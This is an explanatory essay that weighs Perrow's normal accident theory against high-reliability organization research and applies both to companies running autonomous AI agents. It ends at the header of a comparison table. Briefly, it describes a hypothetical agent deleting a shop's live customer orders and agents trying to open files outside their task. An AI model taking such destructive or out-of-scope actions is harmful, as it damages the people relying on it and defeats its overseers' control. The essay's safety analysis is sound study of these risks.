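# Can Organizations That Deploy Autonomous AI Agents Be Highly Reliable, or Are Accidents Normal?

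## The two theories and what an agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database, without a person choosing each step. Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to fix a bug in its checkout page. The agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the shop's tests, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps dozens of times, before it reports that the bug is fixed. The tests need a database, and if the password in the settings file opens the live database instead of the test copy, the agent's routine command to clear old test records will delete real customers' orders without any employee having typed or approved it.

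The shop is a deploying organization, meaning any organization that runs agents on real systems, whether it built the model or bought access to it. Its owner wants to know whether good management can prevent incidents like this one. Organizational researchers have debated a more general version of that question since the 1980s, mostly about nuclear plants, chemical works and warships, and they divide into two schools. Normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that some technologies will eventually have accidents that no management can prevent. High-reliability theory, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a few years later, holds that certain organizations run such technologies for decades with very few serious failures, and that others can learn how they do it.

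### Perrow's argument

Perrow started from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, all as they should have. The valve then stuck open, but control room instruments showed it as closed, so cooling water escaped as steam without the operators knowing. No instrument measured the water over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in a connected tank. It read high, so they cut back the emergency water for fear of overfilling the tank. The core overheated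 and partly melted. Very little radioactivity escaped, and later studies found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The regulator blames a mixture of broken equipment, poor design and human error. Perrow, who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and published his own account as *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), drew a harsher conclusion. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators." In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry that condenses the theory, Perrow counts four separate failures. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced accurate but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do.

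Perrow's general argument starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail at times. People add safeguards, such as alarms and backup pumps, to prevent, detect or limit these failures, and the safeguards usually work. But occasionally two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if the parts of the system depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before anyone understands what is happening. More care makes individual failures rarer but does not remove the unforeseen combinations, and a system with many connections has a great many of those. An accident of this kind is called a normal accident, or system accident, because it is inherent in the system, though Perrow thought such accidents were rare.

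Component failure accidents, in which one part breaks and the damage follows a path that people can understand, are far more common. Perrow regarded these as preventable. His theory is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It does not cover most accidents, and its claim of inevitability applies only to systems that combine two properties.

The first property is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Signs of it include feedback loops, components that serve several others, so that a single fault affects them all, and operators who have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. It depends little on size. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another creates a path for faults to spread, whereas a long assembly line has no such path between its middle and its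 end. *Normal Accidents* (2019), from the US health research agency AHRQ, gives a plainer definition, calling a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do.

Tight coupling, the second property, means that there is little time, slack or substitution between steps, so that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. The process cannot wait, its order cannot change, and the only buffers available are those that designers put there in advance. In a loosely coupled system people can pause, reorder the work or make do with something else. The two properties vary independently. By the health agency's reckoning many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are tightly coupled as well. Crossing the two gives four kinds of system, with one of Perrow's own examples in each:

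| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A dam failure may be impossible to stop, but it is easy to understand, because engineers know what a dam does and can inspect it for the faults that matter. On an assembly line, faults are easy to see and isolate. A university has many surprising interactions between departments, timetables and people, but it can tolerate them because almost everything can wait. A colleague can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision the next week. Of the four, only the nuclear plant has failures that are both hard to understand and quick to spread. Its operators need time to work out an unfamiliar combination of faults, and tight coupling leaves them too little. That is why Perrow thought trying harder would not be enough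 in such systems. He also thought they need central control and local discretion at the same time, which is hard to arrange. Where a single accident could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it.

Redesign can change a technology's place in Perrow's table, a point that summaries of his work usually underplay. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes put more space between aircraft. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow allowed that even nuclear plants might become highly reliable in time, but he denied that better management of an unchanged system would be enough.

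Perrow sometimes overstated his argument. In one passage he wrote that complexity and coupling "inevitably will produce an accident". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary that applies the theory to an aviation case, objects that he cannot quite have meant this, since the two characteristics do not produce accidents on their own. Something has to fail first, so a complex, tightly coupled system can run for years without an accident. That record would not refute the theory, which makes the theory hard to test.

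It can be tested on single incidents, though, with three questions. Was there more than one failure? Did the failures interact in a way that was unforeseen and that the people dealing with them could not understand at the time? Did coupling prevent recovery before the harm occurred? An incident is a system accident only if the answer to all three is yes. For Three Mile Island, the answer to the first two is clearly yes. The third is slightly less clear, because a newcomer to the control room worked out the problem after about two hours, when half the core had already melted but the rest could still be saved.

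The online shop's lost orders, by contrast, fail the test. One can count two failures, a live password where a practice one belonged and an account with the power to delete. But anybody who opened the settings file could have seen the danger, and nobody would have found the deletion mysterious. It was quick, and irreversible if the shop had no backup copy, but that answers only the third question. An essay on AIhub makes a similar point about machines that delete production environments (the live systems that customers use). It says that people defined the machine's permissions, designed its training process and authorized its deployment. Its complaint that talk of autonomous behaviour hides those choices can also apply to talk of normal accidents.

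Perrow himself used the term "system accident" strictly. The most famous disasters in the years after his book came out were the Challenger space shuttle explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and he classed none of them as a true system accident. He wrote that in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. He did not think the company at Three Mile Island had tried very hard to prevent accidents either, but it alarmed him that an accident would have happened there eventually even if it had. Other scholars have used the term less carefully, and several of those discussed below apply it to disasters that Perrow had excluded.

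He also separated accidents from catastrophes. After a cloud of pesticide chemicals killed thousands in Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None were, because the wind, the time of day, who lived nearby or the warning time happened to be different. A run of harmless accidents may therefore be due more to luck than to safety.

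### The organizations that did not fail

In 1984 three Berkeley academics set out to observe organizations that had every opportunity to fail disastrously but did not. *Safety in mind*, published by Flight Safety Australia, describes them as a political scientist who had been a Marine Corps pilot (Todd La Porte), a psychologist (Karlene Roberts) and a physicist (Gene Rochlin). Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the three organizations they chose: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. An early article by the group gives the utility's management of its power grid as the third case, so the project's scope seems to have changed slightly.

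That article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), is about the carriers. By ordinary standards, they should have frequent fatal accidents. Aircraft take off and land on a short, pitching deck, among fuel and live bombs, and much of the crew is about twenty years old. Almost the entire crew turns over about every forty months. No single person knows all the tasks involved, and much of the knowledge is not in any manual. A chief petty officer on the flight deck told the researchers that "on paper, it can't, and it don't" work.

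As far as the researchers could tell, it works because crews constantly practice and check. When a plane lands, its hook catches a cable, and crews must set each of the four engines that control the cables to suit that plane's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening as the settings go out over the communications net, and two separate stations repeat them. Experienced listeners listen mainly for anything that deviates from the routine. By April 1987, planes had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. For the whole fleet, veterans recalled perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of around one in a million. That estimate rests partly on memory, and the Navy kept no record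 of wrong settings that somebody caught in time.

The performance was also expensive to maintain. When the Navy cut one carrier's training by two weeks to save money, the ship had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers thought this put the crew and equipment in visibly more danger.

A high-reliability organization, or HRO, is one that operates a hazardous technology at high volume with very few serious failures. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, Roberts gave the label to organizations that could repeatedly have failed with catastrophic results and did not, and judged them on relative measures such as collisions per number of movements or outages per hours of service. Similarly, if an organization that deploys AI agents reports three bad incidents in a year, the public can tell very little about its reliability without knowing how many tasks the agents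 carried out and how many of those could have ended badly.

In this literature, reliability means doing the intended task consistently, and safety means not causing harm. An agent can be reliable but unsafe if it closes every ticket it receives and leaks customer data in the process. It can also be harmless only because it never finishes anything. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that had to be both reliable and safe. Rochlin later proposed criteria for an HRO, which Roberts reproduces. Two of them are that the organization cannot easily trade safety against capacity, because the consequences of error are too great, and that it dare not learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again. Most companies that run agents meet neither criterion today, since they can tolerate a good deal of failure and many of them learn by trying things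 out.

The carriers and control centres were themselves complex and tightly coupled, so the two schools are arguing about the same corner of Perrow's table. They could both be right about the same ship, since Perrow claims that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable in the long run, and the Berkeley school claims that some organizations make them very rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons and sided more with Perrow.

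### Five principles

Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn such observations into advice for organizations in general. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) gives five principles, three for anticipating trouble and two for containing it, and illustrates them with a failure. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres of overgrown land to remove fuel that might feed a larger fire. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did about $1 billion of damage around Los Alamos. Weick and Sutcliffe wrote for managers and did not have AI agents in mind, so the applications to agents below are extrapolations.

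Preoccupation with failure means treating even a small lapse as a possible sign that something is wrong with the whole system. In the two weeks before the burn, four other deliberate fires nearby had escaped, which made neighbouring agencies nervous, but the burn still went ahead. A team running agents would investigate every attempt by an agent to open a file outside its task, including those blocked by a permission limit. A blocked attempt is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and the team loses only the time it spends reading about it.

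The second principle is reluctance to simplify, which means distrusting convenient labels and continuing to consider several interpretations of an event. The leader of the burn rated its difficulty using the wrong scale, which had been posted online. The fire was rated low to moderate in complexity, but on the correct scale it would have been moderate to high, which was beyond the leader's qualifications and called for a larger crew. Organizations that deploy agents have convenient labels too, such as "low-risk task" and "the model made a mistake." The latter ends an inquiry before anyone has asked why the mistake reached a live system.

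Sensitivity to operations is close attention to what is happening at the front line, rather than to what the plan or the budget assumes. On the mountain, the leader asked for a fresh crew to keep the fire under control, but a dispatcher refused to send one until the leader declared the fire out of control. For agents, sensitivity to operations means knowing which agents are running, which passwords they hold, and which systems they can change. Organizations often lack this knowledge.

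Weick and Sutcliffe use "commitment to resilience" to mean the ability to detect errors, keep them small and recover from the ones that get through. They write that an HRO still has errors, but "errors don't disable it." The fire crew had lost this ability by the morning, after close to thirty hours of work without relief. To be resilient, the online shop would need a backup copy of the orders, a rehearsed way to restore it and a quick way to cancel an agent's access. The rehearsal matters as much as the copy, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

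Deference to expertise, the last of the five, lets whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and faces no penalty for being wrong. The engineer who looks after the shop's database should be able to stop an agent in the same way, without first finding a manager. But relying on an expert can also make people less watchful. Weick and Sutcliffe suspect that the presence of a legendary firefighter at the New Mexico burn may have led others to relax, because they assumed such an expert would notice anything wrong. People who work beside a very capable agent might relax for the same reason.

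### The first applications to AI

Researchers applied this debate to AI before agents were widely used. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, took the high-reliability side. Dietterich argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as an HRO, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot meet that standard. The note uses an earlier version of the five principles, in which the fifth is "under-specification of structures", meaning that any member can raise an alarm and halt the work. Its main example is face recognition by police in South Wales. Over 15 deployments at public events, they identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought this rate was tolerable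 if officers checked every alarm, but not if the same software ran in the body camera of an officer facing someone who might be armed.

The two police cases differ because the control room has more time to spare than the officer in the street, who has none. Perrow calls this coupling, which suggests that a high-reliability argument needs some of his concepts to say where high reliability is possible. Dietterich also made a more adventurous proposal, that AI systems should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to halt operations when they find it. His note gives no evidence that an organization using AI had met the standard it sets.

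Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, sided with Perrow. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), he argued that AI systems fit Perrow's dangerous category of complex, tightly coupled systems at least as well as nuclear plants do. They are opaque, because nobody can fully trace why a neural network gives a particular output, and when they are connected to networks or compete with one another, they act too fast for a human supervisor to step in. Maas concluded that large, cascading errors were inevitable. Extra safeguards could increase the risk by adding parts that fail in their own ways and by encouraging operators to trust the machine. Opacity also makes it hard to learn from near misses, because people may not know what one looks like.

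The argument has exceptions, which matter more now than they did in 2018. Maas thought the risk was manageable where a human organization stands between the system's output and any irreversible result, and where everyone involved has an interest in safety. Most of the remedies, which Maas admits are largely speculative, would move AI out of Perrow's category of complex, tightly coupled systems by reducing the coupling or opacity, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and avoiding having everyone run the same design. Maas pointed out that such changes are easier to make to software than to a reactor because people can reconfigure software. If that is right, accidents are inevitable in AI systems as people tend to build them, but an organization deploying AI has choices that a plant manager in 1979 did not have.

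Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart and reached a different conclusion about the present. They wrote that current systems were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another. They expected that to change and thought a normal accident was only a matter of time. To Perrow's two properties they added availability (almost anyone can obtain a model, but few can obtain a reactor) and incompleteness (models are accurate only up to a point, and often less accurate in new settings). Both worries are reasonable, but neither describes how parts interact, and incompleteness looks more like a source of component failures.

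All three papers predate the wide use of agents, and some of their examples use Perrow loosely. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, and Maas listed Challenger among the disasters that the theory helps to explain, but Perrow rejected both as system accidents. The two papers disagree about coupling largely because they consider different examples. Maas wrote about trading algorithms and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were thinking mainly of language models, whose output a person would often read before anything happened. They assumed that AI systems could not start on tasks for which nobody had designed them, and they suggested that a simple screen asking the user to confirm each operation could keep coupling low as models gained control of other machinery. When an agent has a command line, the text that the model writes is the command, and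 it takes effect at once, without a person reading it first, unless the deploying organization has added a delay or a check.

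## What older industries show about each theory

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers had each argued mainly from cases that favoured their own side. In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan studied a case that should have favoured the Berkeley side, the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, but his research led him to agree more with Perrow, which he had not expected. According to lecture slides on the book from UNESP, a Brazilian state university, he started out believing, among other things, that a serious nuclear accident in the United States was very unlikely, that backup systems gave enough protection, and that organizations learn by trial and error.

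### Sagan's test

Sagan drew opposite predictions from the two theories. If the high-reliability researchers were right, serious accidents should not happen where leaders put safety first, backups exist, people on the spot have authority to act, crews train constantly and everyone learns from errors. *High reliability organizations* quotes a passage in which he called this view a plausible claim that good organizations can make up for human weaknesses, and denied that it rested on a "naive belief" in rational individuals. If Perrow was right, the same measures would fall short. Safety would compete with other military goals, backups would add connections that nobody fully understood, and people who feared blame would report their errors badly or not at all.

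The absence of an accidental nuclear war could not show which theory was right, because Perrow also expected such accidents to be rare. So Sagan examined records of particular episodes to see whether the recommended safety measures were in place and whether they had made any difference. According to the UNESP slides, he considered this a hard test for Perrow's theory because good organization should have worked there if it could work anywhere. Preventing accidental war was a high priority for the country's leaders, the crews lived apart from civilian life under strict discipline, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident.

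Several of his most alarming cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 25, 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. Guards had heard warnings about Soviet saboteurs. The shooting set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly signalled that war had begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

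During the tensest days of the Cuban missile crisis, a U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia on a flight to collect samples from Soviet nuclear tests, which nobody had thought to cancel. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, but it turned back in time. On the morning of October 28, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a missile attack. They reported a missile heading for Florida, and the mistake became clear only when nothing exploded. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch when the alert came. The base put nuclear warheads on its other missiles and then launched the test missile on schedule, apparently without anyone asking how the launch would look to the Soviets.

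The Duluth alarm meets two of the three conditions for a system accident. A guard's mistake and a faulty alarm in another state combined in a way that nobody had foreseen and that the pilots could not understand at the time. It does not meet the third condition, tight coupling, because an official with a car had time to intervene. Somebody or something always stops a near miss, so near misses are better evidence of interactive complexity than of tight coupling.

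Sagan concluded that individual good sense, the restraint of outsiders such as the Soviet pilots, and luck deserved much of the credit that the theory gives to good organization. Backups, discipline and learning from errors had not made the arsenal safe. In some respects he was more pessimistic than Perrow. Strict discipline can encourage a unit to protect itself by hiding its errors, departments have conflicting interests, organizations face obstacles to learning, and safety is hard to measure. Craig's *Testing Organisation Man* goes further, arguing from Sagan's evidence that accidents are likely to cause a nuclear war at some point.

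However, Sagan collected close calls, and nobody knows how many comparable occasions passed without trouble. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war*, which follows Sagan wherever accounts differ, describes its list as only a fraction of the reported false alarms on the American side. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that the system was well defended. Sagan makes a good case for luck, but a reader who began by crediting the system's defenses could keep a fair amount of that view.

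### The exchange of 1994

Both camps were able to respond the next year in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, Bourrier (2011), a sociologist who has done fieldwork at one of the Berkeley group's sites, describes what followed. She credits Sagan with starting the controversy and with the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" that the two theories have carried ever since.

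In his reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte denied that the Berkeley work competed with Perrow's and presented it as a continuation. Perrow had explained why such organizations ought to fail, and the Berkeley group wanted to know how a few of them did not. Perrow rejected this account and accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", meaning they had become too close to the crews they studied to judge them objectively.

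The accusation is hard to assess because the group published little about its methods. According to one of the few descriptions, three senior researchers followed two ships over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time and typing up their notes every few hours. Crews may well behave better when researchers are on board. But Perrow and Sagan's sources were biased too, because they worked largely from documents that people wrote after something had gone wrong, which leave out the thousands of ordinary days when somebody caught the mistake.

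Rochlin came to regret the name "high-reliability organizations." According to Bourrier, he would have preferred "reliability-seeking," because "high reliability" suggests that someone measured the organizations against a fixed standard and they passed. Companies have since adopted "high reliability" as a mark of excellence. An AI company that calls itself a high-reliability organization is so far only stating an ambition.

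### What researchers have measured

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this cannot show that high-reliability practices prevented meltdowns, because the industry's equipment, operator training and regulation all changed after 1979. Comparisons between plants are more useful. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, observed how two plants handled their scheduled shutdowns, when hundreds of refuelling, testing and repair jobs have to be coordinated while some cooling equipment keeps running. This work creates conflict between maintenance crews, who want to get on with the job, and operators, who want nobody to disturb the plant.

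One plant put a planning centre of almost a hundred people between operators and maintenance crews, and Bourrier found very little friction between them. The other employed 37 planners and let the two groups negotiate face to face, which both found difficult but necessary. A French plant Bourrier had studied earlier was even further from the Berkeley description. The groups there had little in common, and managers acknowledged workers' skills only tacitly, for example by leaving gaps in the written procedures for them to fill. The plant still had an impressive safety record. These qualitative studies cover only a few plants, but they are enough to cast doubt on the idea that all reliable organizations must share one culture.

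The best numbers in the original research came from the aircraft carrier Enterprise, which had 250,000 landings without a recorded loss from a wrong cable setting. Nobody compared the ship with a similar one that worked differently. Better equipment probably explains part of the record. Leveson and colleagues mention the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing system, which the Navy introduced slowly over decades. They also point out that the researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences.

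In 2001 the US Navy submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing. In the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003), Roberts blamed this partly on a sonar operator and another technician who did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required them to. In Roberts's view, the submarine had gone from a high-reliability culture to a low-reliability one within hours.

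Most of the measurement comes from hospitals, which have tried to copy the carriers and nuclear plants for about twenty years. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) reviews the results. The most striking figures come from a study that scored high-reliability practice from 1 to 7. Each additional point was associated with 25 percent fewer medication errors and 37 percent fewer patient falls. Other factors could explain this association. A ward with enough nurses, for example, has more time both to discuss its errors and to help patients to the bathroom. Vogus is also the first author of that study, so he is partly reviewing his own work.

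Other results are mixed. The University of Mississippi Medical Center reported improvements of about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the measure, after adopting the principles. In a survey of 46 children's hospitals that had committed to high reliability, 80 percent reported that they were "approaching" it and none rated itself a beginner, a result that reflects the design of the questionnaire more than the reliability of the hospitals. A follow-up in the same network compared the answers with an index of serious harm to patients. A culture of safety was associated with less harm, but leadership and formal process improvement were not. In a Canadian children's hospital, interviewers found that most staff could name measures that reflected the first three of Weick and Sutcliffe's principles. Resilience and deference to expertise were less well established, and the programme had often been aimed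 at nurses, who rank below the doctors.

A study claims that one hospital programme reduced serious safety events to zero over nine years. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on an internet forum, describes the study and expresses disbelief at the result. The count depended on staff filing reports and a risk specialist deciding whether to ask for an investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually left it to the nurses. The fall to zero could mean that patients stopped coming to serious harm, or that fewer cases were reported and investigated.

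PSNet's primer *High Reliability* (2019, last reviewed in 2024) finds that few studies report how high-reliability principles affect patient safety. The evidence moderately supports the view that high-reliability practice reduces common, countable errors such as falls and wrong doses. But these are mostly what Perrow would have called component failures, and he never doubted that good management could reduce them. The hospital studies provide very little evidence about the rare combinations of failures that the two schools were arguing about.

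### Can either theory be wrong?

Leveson and colleagues complain that the literature offers no systematic way to decide between the two theories. A follower of Perrow can call an airliner crash normal, while a follower of the Berkeley school can credit good organization when the number of crashes falls. The submarine Greeneville is an example of how easily this problem arises. If a submarine stops being a high-reliability organization at the moment its crew makes a fatal mistake, then by definition no high-reliability organization will ever have an accident.

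Perrow had a similar problem. He conceded in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged how complex and coupled an industry was partly by how often it had system accidents. If he did, his chart would fit the accident record even if his theory were wrong.

Leveson and colleagues try to avoid this circular reasoning by comparing the chart with accident rates, and the two match poorly. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner, yet airliners crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Manufacturing is in the safest corner, although it includes refineries and chemical plants with high accident rates. Mining ranks fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow has a partial defence, because his theory predicts system accidents and most deaths in mines have simpler causes. But this defence makes the theory even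 harder to test, because researchers must then sort accidents by type before counting them.

They argue that Perrow should have classified designs rather than industries, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Perrow put space missions in the dangerous corner, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. The same objection applies to the Berkeley school. Besides using the separation rules that Perrow had noted, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, so a controller has time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. On this view, the famous high-reliability organizations were never in the dangerous corner, so their success does not show that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe. This seems to mean that organizations should loosen the coupling first, and that good habits can then handle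 the remaining risk.

Another weakness is how the Berkeley group chose its cases. Bourrier stresses that the researchers deliberately picked organizations that already met society's demands for reliable performance. They never planned to sample widely and sort the reliable from the unreliable. This is a sensible way to discover what reliable organizations do, but it cannot show that these organizations' habits prevent accidents. Showing that would also require looking for organizations that had the same habits and failed anyway.

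### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Perrow defined accidents as the result of failures, and the Berkeley group assumed that a system would be safe if every person and part did its job reliably. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft, contradicts both. When its legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew to expect. The software took the signal to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, but the craft crashed because its designers had overlooked how these parts would interact.

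This would not count as a system accident under the strict definition, which requires more than one failure, although it has everything else that worried Perrow. Agents could easily cause accidents of the same kind. For example, the online shop's agent might delete old records as instructed, and a nightly program might then copy the reduced database over the only backup. Neither has failed, but the shop has lost the old records.

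Leveson and colleagues also qualify the Berkeley group's praise for front-line judgement. A junior sailor's authority over a carrier landing is only to call it off, which is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another plane taking off. Stopping an AI agent can also be safe or risky. An agent that is reading files can safely stop at any moment, but stopping one halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish.

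### Hazards that people already knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think the debate gives too much attention to surprise. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, they argue that people knew about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that these were freak accidents arising from unforeseeable interactions. They see the same preconditions throughout the information technology sector, including constant rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news.

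Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, partly supports the high reliability theorists. The presidential commission on the accident found that the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and that operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned about this, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

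The argument has limits. Large organizations know about thousands of hazards, so after a disaster it is easy to find a memo that mentioned the right one. Some of Kroll and colleagues' own examples also don't fit. In one, software meant to direct extra care to the sickest patients used past spending to measure illness. Because less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, the software underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure introduced it. Perrow's theory readily explains this kind of failure to foresee a hazard.

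*Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), a study of military software, describes a clearer case. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that struck a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* concludes that this was not a normal accident, because people understood its cause, and that a better Army culture could not have prevented it, because the problem was the distance between the soldiers and the contractor, Raytheon.

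The second half of that conclusion is debatable. Knowing how crews actually use a machine is what Weick and Sutcliffe mean by sensitivity to operations. But that knowledge had to pass from one organization to another, and the Berkeley researchers mostly studied what happens inside one. *Machine Failing* argues that both theories consider a system too late, after the military has begun using it. It cites an estimate from military aviation that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions come at the concept stage, and it blames a style of development in which users first try the software when it is too late to change the design. It tests this argument on three accidents and one success. The success was software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, after developers had improved it in repeated rounds with its users.

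Most companies that run agents are in the soldiers' position. They buy access to a model that somebody else trained and learn how it behaves by using it. Unlike the soldiers, they can usually make some of the important decisions, such as which systems the model may access.

### How much a clean record proves

Roberts considered an organization highly reliable if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have occurred. Only tasks that could have led to catastrophe count, so an AI agent that drafts ten thousand birthday greetings adds nothing to the total.

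A simple piece of statistics, the rule of three, shows how much such a record proves. Suppose that every run carries the same unknown chance *p* of disaster and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of *n* runs without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of *p*, set this equal to 0.05, so that a clean record would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck. For small *p* the solution is very close to 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Here is what the rule gives for several records, using round numbers:

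| Record without the failure in question | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 600 agent tasks at the online shop | 1 in 200 tasks |
| 30,000 opportunities for disaster, enough for Roberts's label | 1 in 10,000 |
| 250,000 landings on the Enterprise | 1 in 83,000 landings |
| 4,500 years of operation by US reactors since 1979, added together | 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year |
| 75 years without an accidental nuclear war | 1 in 25 per year |

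These upper limits are higher than most people would guess, though the true rates may be far lower. With a little over 90 American reactors operating, a rate of 1 in 1,500 would mean a meltdown somewhere in the country about every sixteen years, and the record since 1979 only just rules that out. To show that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one run in a million, a company would need three million relevant runs without a disaster.

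When failures have occurred, researchers can estimate the rate directly. The AI company Anthropic found 6 harmful runs among 141,006 test runs of its models, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, ten million runs would contain about 425 harmful ones, but an estimate based on only six failures is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 160 to 930. An organization with this failure rate would have a better than one-in-four chance of completing 30,000 runs without a harmful one, and might then believe that it had met Roberts's standard.

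The figure of 425 can't be reliably applied to ordinary use. Tests often probe the limits of what a model can do, so they may provoke behaviour that routine bookkeeping would not, but ordinary work may give an agent live passwords and customer records that a test would withhold. Models, tools and safeguards also differ between organizations, and the damage from a single harmful run can range from trivial to enormous. Nor are the runs fully independent, because thousands of agents may share one model and one mistaken setting and so can fail together. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how a rate that looks tiny in testing can produce hundreds of incidents at scale.

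### The conditions behind the good records

Leveson and colleagues doubt that most organizations could copy the famous cases, because those cases had unusual advantages. La Porte and a colleague wrote that the people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The technology changed slowly, and safety was often nearly the whole purpose of the job. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, whereas a chemical company's main purpose is to make chemicals, which it must do safely.

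Bourrier adds that the original definition of a high-reliability organization put society's demand for operation without failure first and the organization's internal habits second. Later enthusiasts tend to forget this condition. Another difference, according to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, is that controllers and deck crews repeat much the same task and soon find out if they have done it badly, while AI researchers often do not.

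Stable staff, one of the supposed conditions, is less necessary than it sounds. The carriers made up for rapid turnover with constant training, which suggests that an organization can replace experience with practice if it is willing to pay for the training. Nobody has measured these conditions across the organizations that run agents, so the last two columns of the table are judgements.

| Condition | Organizations in the original research | AI laboratories | Ordinary companies |
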